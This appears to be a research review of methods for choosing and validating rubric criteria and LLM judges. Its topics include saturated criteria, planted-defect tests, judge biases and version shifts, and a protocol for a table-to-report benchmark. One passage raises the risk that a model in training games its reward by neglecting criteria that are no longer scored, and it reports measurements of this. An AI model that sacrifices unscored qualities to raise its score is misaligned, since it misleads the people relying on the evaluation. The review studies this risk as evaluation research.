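In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed criteria through training in more detail. They trained a small model to write video scripts, and the model wrote eight for each request. When all eight earn full marks on a criterion, their method may replace it with one about a way the scripts still differ. It changes at most three criteria at a time and keeps the others, even those on which every script scores low, since the model may still have to learn to meet those.

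In one case, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so the criterion that checked for this was replaced with one that checked whether the events had a coherent cause. One script scored zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events. Another kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues.

The best version of the method averaged 75.80 out of 100 on fixed tests, 3.82 points more than training with unchanging criteria. It replaced saturated criteria with checks for specific flaws, which worked better than rewarding desirable qualities. Five students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method produced each one. The majority preferred the new method's script in 38 pairs and the other script in 13.

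Tian and colleagues also adapted DR Tulu's method to scripts. The adaptation averaged 70.37, slightly less than the 71.98 for fixed criteria. They suggest that filtering criteria by spread can discard some that are still useful. The adaptation left out the web searches central to DR Tulu, so the result is weak evidence about how well that method works for research reports.

New criteria often saturated too. In 78% of the 3,336 replacements, scores on the new criteria varied among the same eight scripts. The researchers then followed 846 of the criteria that had revealed a shortcoming. By the second pass through the training data, all eight new scripts received full marks on 24.5% of these criteria.

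### Can a system get worse on a criterion that is no longer scored?

If evaluators drop a saturated criterion, systems may get worse on it without anyone noticing. In the earlier example with three systems, dropping the language criterion would put C ahead of A on completeness alone, by 7.0 to 6.0, although C's grammar is much worse. The risk is greater in training, where a model can gain points by sacrificing a quality that no longer affects its score.

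Tian and colleagues tested this for 940 replacements by having the model write new scripts and scoring them on the old criteria.

| When the model wrote the scripts | Groups with full marks for all eight | Individual scripts with full marks | Average score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the criteria were replaced | 100% | 100% | 1.000 |
| End of the first pass | 56.0% | 86.6% | 0.943 |
| End of training | 66.3% | 90.4% | 0.957 |

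Part of the fall from 100% to 56% is a selection effect. The method replaced these criteria because eight scripts in a row had earned full marks, and some of those runs were lucky. If each script independently had a 95% chance of full marks, all eight would still earn them 66% of the time. Mistaking luck for saturation is more common in smaller groups. When the researchers looked at only four of the eight scripts, 13.2% of the criteria that seemed saturated were not saturated in the full group.

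Scores on the old criteria then rose between the two later checks, so the model didn't keep getting worse on them after it stopped being trained on them. But without a comparison group that kept the old criteria, the results can't show whether replacing them did some harm. They do show that a perfect score on one small sample doesn't prove the model will keep meeting a criterion.

A criterion can also be removed from the score without being deleted. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that improves an agent's *harness*, the software that manages a language model's tools, memory and instructions. RuHarness moves criteria between four states. A new criterion starts on *probation* and becomes *active* once it proves useful for diagnosing failures. It becomes *dormant* when those failures stop, and can become active again if they return.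 Criteria that remain uninformative are *retired*.

RuHarness improved agents' performance on unseen tasks more than rival methods did, averaging 53.7% with one of the two models tested, compared with 49.2% for the best rival. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the dormant state contributed, and none of the tests focused on report writing. The idea would still be easy to transfer to a report benchmark, which could stop scoring grammar on every report and instead check a random sample from each new system. If 10% of a system's reports had serious grammatical faults, a sample of 30 would include at least one such report about 96% of the time. The judge would still have to notice the faults, and the evaluator would need a rule for when to resume full scoring.

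A dormant criterion suits a quality that evaluators only need to monitor. If failure would make a report unusable, a threshold criterion is safer, because it applies to every system in every comparison. Under the UK guidance, options that fall below a minimum are likewise rejected before the rest are weighed up.

In one of Rubricon's examples, a user asks what to do about a friend who has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and difficulty breathing. The draft rubric required answers not to suggest that the friend could safely stay at home or that over-the-counter medicine would be enough. Rubricon removed both requirements as too shallow, since an answer with no useful advice could satisfy them. After it removed these and other criteria, the correlation between the rubric's ranking of the eight answers and that of a physician's rubric rose from 0.420 to 0.925. The shorter rubric was better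 for ranking those answers, but a benchmark should also be able to reject a future answer that says the friend can stay at home, because that advice would be dangerous.

A threshold works only if the evaluator applies it to individual reports. A system that scores 9.9 for language on 95 reports and 2 on the other five averages 9.5, which would pass almost any minimum. A limit on the share of reports that may fail would expose the five bad ones. That limit should depend on what readers can tolerate. They may accept a few reports with clumsy grammar but not even one with dangerous medical advice.

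## How can the choice of criteria be tested?

An evaluator who picks criteria because they separate the systems can't then cite that separation as evidence that the choice was good, because chance alone can produce it. Suppose two systems are equally good and the evaluator tests ten independent criteria at the 5% level. The chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the evaluator keeps only that criterion, the benchmark will seem to separate the systems well even though they are equally good.

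Choosing criteria because they show large gaps also exaggerates the size of those gaps. In the earlier example, criterion B had a standard error of 0.24 points with 50 reports per system. With that much noise, the largest of ten gaps between equal systems would typically be about 0.44 points, while the expected gap on new reports would be zero. False alarms are less likely when criteria overlap, but they tend to appear on several criteria at once. Three criteria can therefore seem to confirm one another when all three reflect the same chance variation.

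### New systems and new tasks

Researchers can choose criteria on one set of reports and test them on *held-out data*, meaning systems, tasks or reports that played no part in the choice. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for T2R-bench.

To test a choice of criteria, the evaluator needs reports by new systems on new tasks. A random split of the existing reports isn't enough, because every system would appear in both halves. Suppose one system always states the period its data covers and its rivals never do. A criterion that checks for this would separate those systems on any number of new tasks, but it might not separate next year's systems. Testing new systems on the old tasks isn't enough either, since a criterion might work only because many of those tasks happen to be about trends over time.

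Related material has to stay on one side of the split. Two versions of the same model write in similar ways, and T2R-bench has about two questions per table on average, so splitting by question could put the same table in both halves.

Held-out data also work only once. If the evaluator changes the criteria after seeing the results, those results become part of the selection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* faced this problem when it set the thresholds of a new audit after some of the data had come in. It then froze the thresholds and tested them on two later pairs of judges.

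Separation on held-out data shows only that a gap is repeatable. A count of headings could pass easily.

### Agreement with experts on each criterion

Comparing scores with expert ratings can help show whether a criterion measures the quality it is named after, but each criterion has to be compared separately. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of AI answers to questions about eye conditions, a model judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist at a kappa of 0.79 on both accuracy and empathy, but only 0.44 on completeness. A single overall figure would have hidden the weak criterion. The ophthalmologist and a doctor in specialist training agreed at only 0.57 on completeness, so some of the disagreement may come from how completeness was defined rather than from the judge.

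The percentage of matching verdicts can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 model judges across about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that alone would bring kappa down only to 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Evaluators should publish both figures and say how each treats ties.

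A judge can also agree with people by using a shortcut. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that used only surface features such as length and punctuation. These reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that agrees with experts 70% of the time might therefore be relying on little more than surface features. Evaluators should check how well length alone predicts their experts' scores.

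Expert scores can also reveal a halo effect, where a judge lets a text's other qualities influence its score on the target criterion. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) divides texts into two groups. In the first, the experts' score on the target criterion is close to their scores on the other criteria, and in the second it is very different. The split is made within each level of the experts' target score to keep the groups comparable. A judge with a halo effect should do worse on the second group, so the paper measures the effect with CorrGap, the difference between the judge's correlations with the experts in the two groups.

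On the SummEval summaries, three general-purpose judges of factual consistency had statistically significant gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. A method that checks each fact separately had gaps of about 0.05, which were not significant. Li and Chaturvedi found significant gaps for most judges and tasks. However, their test needs many expert scores, because with 100 reports and correlations near 0.5, the correlations in the two groups could differ by 0.3 by chance.

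Agreement with experts can't reveal a fault that the experts also miss. Tkachenko and colleagues tested Rubricon by measuring agreement between whole rankings, but such agreement doesn't show that each criterion in the set is sound.

### Planted defects

An evaluator can find out what affects a score by damaging a report in one specific way and scoring it again. Removing a key finding, for example, should lower the completeness score but not the language score. If both fall, the judge is probably reacting to a general impression of the report.

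In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 ways to damage a text, covering 11 criteria, and applied them to 1,000 texts, some of them generated from tables. Each kind of damage was meant to lower the text's quality only on the criterion it targeted and on any broader criterion that includes it. GPT-4 made the edits from worked examples, and people checked their effects. All the judges tested, including GPT-4, the strongest, confused some criteria. Those judges are now old, but the design still works. Zhao and colleagues used a similar approach for ReportLogic, planting logical faults.

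For reports based on tables, the tests might look like this.

| Change to the report | Score that should fall | Scores that should stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a key finding | Completeness | Language |
| Shuffle the sentences in each section | Coherence | Language, numerical accuracy |
| Put verbs in the wrong form | Language | Completeness, depth |
| Keep an observation but remove its explanation | Depth | Language, numerical accuracy |
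| Replace specific advice with generalities | Practicality | Language, numerical accuracy |
| Alter figures taken from the table | Numerical accuracy | Language |

Simple rules can make some of these changes without a language model. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses such rules to shuffle sentences, alter numbers, remove names and cut off the end of a text. People still need to confirm the effects, because one change can affect several criteria. For example, removing a finding may leave a recommendation without support, which should lower coherence as well. A judge also needs access to the table to have a fair chance of detecting an altered figure.

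In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims in four domains went further than their evidence. One model edited the claims, another checked the edits, and three people independently labelled all 478. The researchers intended 288 edits to make a claim broader or more confident and 190 to leave its meaning unchanged. After they removed edits that the labellers read differently than intended or couldn't agree on, 246 of the first kind and 96 of the second remained.

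They calculated two shares for each judge:

*S* = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

*R* = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Both *S* and *R* are necessary because a judge that gives every claim the same verdict has a perfect *S* of 1 but an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off between verdicts so that *S* was at least 0.90.

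At those cut-offs, the judges averaged 0.945 for *S* and only 0.319 for *R*. They usually kept their verdicts when they should have, but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an *R* of 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, with 0.093. The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more confident. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

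These figures probably understate how often the judges detected the edits, because a judge can lower a report's score without crossing the cut-off. A missing finding should also be easier to detect than these edits, which changed only a few words in one sentence. But missing hedges are a serious fault in a report, and these results give little reason to expect a judge to detect them.

Another test that takes little work is to reverse the criterion while keeping the text the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases involving the model Gemma and 32.2% of those involving LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. For example, if one criterion requires an answer to recommend a drug and its reverse requires the answer to warn against it, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both.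 The test therefore works best with criteria that have true opposites.

Planted faults are often cruder than real ones, so a judge that notices a missing section might still overlook a thin one. Passing a test with planted faults also doesn't show that a criterion will separate the systems, since they may all be equally good.

### Changes that should make no difference

The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs damaging edits with reformatting, paraphrase and changes of length, which shouldn't change a sound judge's scores. But whether a change is irrelevant depends on the criterion. Padding shouldn't affect a score for completeness, but it should lower one for concision.

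It is hard to pad a claim without changing its meaning. Chen and colleagues' model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. A majority of annotators judged that 67.4% of the first 46 edits had changed the meaning. A program that filtered out such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening, so their high value of *S* covers formatting, register and word order but not length.

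Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011. But real answers differ in quality as well as length, and the effects of the two on a verdict can cancel out. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead added the same harmless text to answers. They measured a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the newer MiniMax models. The two studies' measures have different scales, but padding is the more direct test because the rest of the answer stays the same.

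Repeating the same request doesn't reveal these biases, because even a useless judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In Norman and colleagues' audit, published in June 2026, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges tested for consistency. It also had the largest position bias, 0.192. Since the researchers showed every pair in both orders, each position should have won half the time, but one won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The audit also used settings that make a model's output as predictable as possible, which favours high reliability.

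### Changing one criterion or the judge

A ranking can depend heavily on a single criterion, so the evaluator should leave out one criterion at a time and recalculate the ranking. In the LongCat team's in-house test, leaving out presentation would have changed the winner. Readers should know how much the result depends on presentation, though this doesn't make it a bad criterion. A stable ranking isn't necessarily better, since five criteria that all measure length would also produce one.

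Changing the judge is a harder test. In their July 2026 study, Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as judges, with two other models for reference, on four sets of answers with known labels. Of 18 comparisons between successive sizes or releases, only two showed a significant change in accuracy after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between those two sizes.

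No judge was best on every set. GLM-5.1 led on two of the sets, and MiniMax-M2.7 and mimo-v2-pro led on one each. Even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers swapped places. Asking one judge several times hardly helped, because it repeated its mistakes. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with a majority of five.

These results concern accuracy on individual answers, so they don't show how often a new judge would reorder the systems. Two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes and favour different systems. The 16 comparisons without a significant change also don't prove that the judges compared are equally accurate.

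*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* directly examined changes in scores and rankings. The study fixed the open judges' versions and had old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The results for the main pool follow.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, standard deviations | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's tau) | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
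| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific explanations and listed more defects for flawed proposals than for sound ones. It detected differences in quality but failed to reflect them in its scores. Anyone who saw only the scores could have wrongly concluded that the proposals were equally good and the criterion saturated. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same judge's scoring of code reviews did not have this problem.

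Some of the turnover in the table is noise, and ties inflate the Mistral figure, because a top 30% is nearly arbitrary when most scores are equal. Rankings of systems should be steadier, since they average many reports. The study still shows why the average score is a poor check on a new judge. It recommends making about 200 trial calls on known examples, then recalibrating if the scores have only shifted, rescoring everything if the order has changed, and rejecting the judge if it no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

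Rankings can also stay similar when the judge changes because the judge doesn't score the whole test. *Omni-Persona* (2026) tested 11 models and found that one measure ranked them similarly under different judges, while another was more sensitive to the choice of judge. A keyword check scored the unanswerable questions, so those scores couldn't change with the judge.

### Comparison with random sets

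A carefully chosen set of criteria should do better than one picked at random. There are only 56 ways to choose three criteria for the ranking from eight candidates, so the evaluator can try them all. If the chosen set is among the best two, a random pick would have done as well less than 4% of the time.

Experts' overall preferences are a better standard for comparing sets of criteria than separation, which would automatically favor the criteria with the widest gaps. Counting how many preferences each set matches on individual tasks is more informative than comparing final rankings, because six systems form only 15 pairs and many sets would tie.

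If most of the 56 sets do equally well, the criteria probably overlap, and the evaluator can choose the cheapest set. The test can't detect a quality that none of the eight candidate criteria covers.

### PDSQI-9, an instrument for clinical summaries

Few benchmarks for language models go through tests like these. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found problems with tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions drawn from the benchmarks. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), from medicine, is a better example to follow. It has nine items for rating a language model's summary of a patient's records, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and succinctness.

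The developers started from an older instrument for clinician-written notes and had experts revise the items over several rounds. GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B then summarised real records from several specialties, and seven physicians rated 779 summaries. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Factor analysis sorted the items into four groups (organisation, clarity, accuracy and utility), which together explained 58% of the variance. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items rise and fall together, was 0.879. For nine items with equal spread, that implies an average correlation of about 0.45, so by the earlier formula they carry about as much information as two independent items. The instrument is better suited to describing a summary's strengths and weaknesses than to providing nine separate judgements of which model is best.

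The developers also checked whether scores behaved as theory predicts. Longer records are harder to condense, and their summaries did score lower for succinctness and organisation, although the correlations were only about −0.2. The scores also clearly distinguished high-quality summaries from poor ones (*p* < 0.001). This test is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show that the instrument can separate two good models.

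Model judges took over some of the scoring only after that. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used 160 summaries to develop its judges and 40 others to test them, and published how much the judges' scores differed from the physicians' for each item. According to *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the best judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human raters, and adding it to the panel or replacing a physician with it did not significantly change the instrument's reliability.

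### A protocol for a table-to-report benchmark

Suppose an evaluator has eight candidate criteria for reports based on tables: the five defined at the start, plus numerical accuracy, concision and decorative formatting. Before any scoring, a panel of readers decides which criteria matter. The evaluator then collects 300 tasks, each about a different table, and divides them into three sets of 100, each with the same mix of languages and table types. The evaluator also splits twelve systems into two groups of six, keeping related models together.

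The first group writes 600 reports on the first set of tasks, and the evaluator can use them to revise the rubrics as often as necessary. The evaluator then locks the rubrics, the judge's version, the prompts, the analysis code and the rules for each decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had six such locks, one for each stage, and listed 17 later amendments, so a lock can allow changes as long as readers can see them.

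Next, the second group writes reports on the second set of tasks, and the result depends on these 600 reports. The evaluator also has each group write reports on the other group's tasks. These 1,200 additional reports help explain any failure.

Six systems form 15 pairs, so eight criteria require 120 comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance level by 120 means a gap between two systems must exceed about 3.5 standard errors to be significant. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and two systems' scores on the same tasks correlate at 0.5, that threshold is about 0.42 points out of 10.

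Three experts who don't know which system wrote each report score all six reports on 20 of the held-out tasks. At 20 minutes per reading, this takes 120 hours. The judge passes if its average distance from the experts, corrected for constant differences in harshness, is at most 0.25 points greater than the experts' distance from one another. A correlation would understate agreement on criteria where the reports hardly differ.

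The evaluator also makes 11 edited copies of each of 100 held-out reports and has people check a sample. Three copies have harmless changes, and each of the others has a defect that targets a different criterion. A criterion passes if its own defect lowers its score by at least one point and the other ten edits change its score by no more than 0.25 on average. Requiring it to pass a separate test for each of those ten edits would reject too many good criteria. If the tests were independent and a good criterion passed each one 86% of the time, it would pass all ten only 22% of the time.

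The rules for each decision are as follows.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Matters to readers, passes the expert and edit tests, and separates at least 5 of the 15 held-out pairs | Use it in the ranking |
| Matters and passes those tests, but separates fewer pairs | Demote it to a minimum if nearly all reports are good enough, otherwise to diagnosis |
| Matters, but fails the expert or edit tests | Rewrite it |
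| Doesn't matter to readers | Drop it |

The next table applies them to invented results. The experts' distance from one another is in brackets.

| Criterion | Pairs separated, first group | Pairs separated, held-out | Judge's distance from experts | Fall after own defect | Change after unrelated edits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | 11 | 10 | 0.4 (0.4) | 3.1 | 0.0 | Rank |
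| Completeness | 9 | 9 | 0.8 (0.7) | 1.9 | 0.1 | Rank |
| Depth | 8 | 7 | 0.9 (0.9) | 1.6 | 0.2 | Rank |
| Practicality | 6 | 1 | 0.9 (1.0) | 1.2 | 0.1 | Diagnosis |
| Language standard | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (0.5) | 2.3 | 0.1 | Minimum |
| Logical coherence | 3 | 2 | 1.4 (0.8) | 0.3 | 0.1 | Rewrite |
| Concision | 7 | 8 | 1.0 (0.8) | 1.1 | 0.6 | Rewrite |
| Decorative formatting | 12 | 12 | 0.4 (0.3) | 2.8 | 0.1 | Drop |

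Decorative formatting separates the most pairs, and the judge passes every test on it, but the readers don't care about it. Scores for language and coherence are both flat. The judge detects bad grammar, so the flat language scores probably mean that the systems write correctly. Its coherence scores barely change when sentences are shuffled, so they reveal little about the reports.

Practicality separated six pairs in the first group but only one in the second. The extra reports can show whether the systems or the tasks caused the change. If systems in the first group still differ in practicality on the new tasks, and those in the second group don't differ on the old ones, the change comes from the systems. The second group may give equally practical advice, which is no reason to rewrite the criterion.

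The evaluator uses the third set of tasks to test the rewritten criteria, running six more systems on it and repeating the checks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a substantially reworded prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test, and the same should apply to a rubric. The evaluator should also use these tasks for the comparison with random sets, because the second set of tasks has already been used to help choose the criteria.

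For every criterion dropped from the ranking, the evaluator should publish the rubric, the judge's version and prompt, the scores for each report, the standard errors and the rule used to drop it. This should include candidate criteria dropped during the first stage, since readers can't judge the risk of a lucky result without knowing how many criteria the evaluator tried. Readers who care about formatting can then use the published scores to add it back and see whether the winner changes.

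The judges' raw responses also matter, because they show whether a score reflects a verdict or a software failure. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first verdict, and the researchers hadn't saved the responses or logged the failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A criterion could similarly fail to separate reports because the software gives every unreadable verdict the same score. The evaluator should therefore also publish how many verdicts were unreadable and what replaced them.
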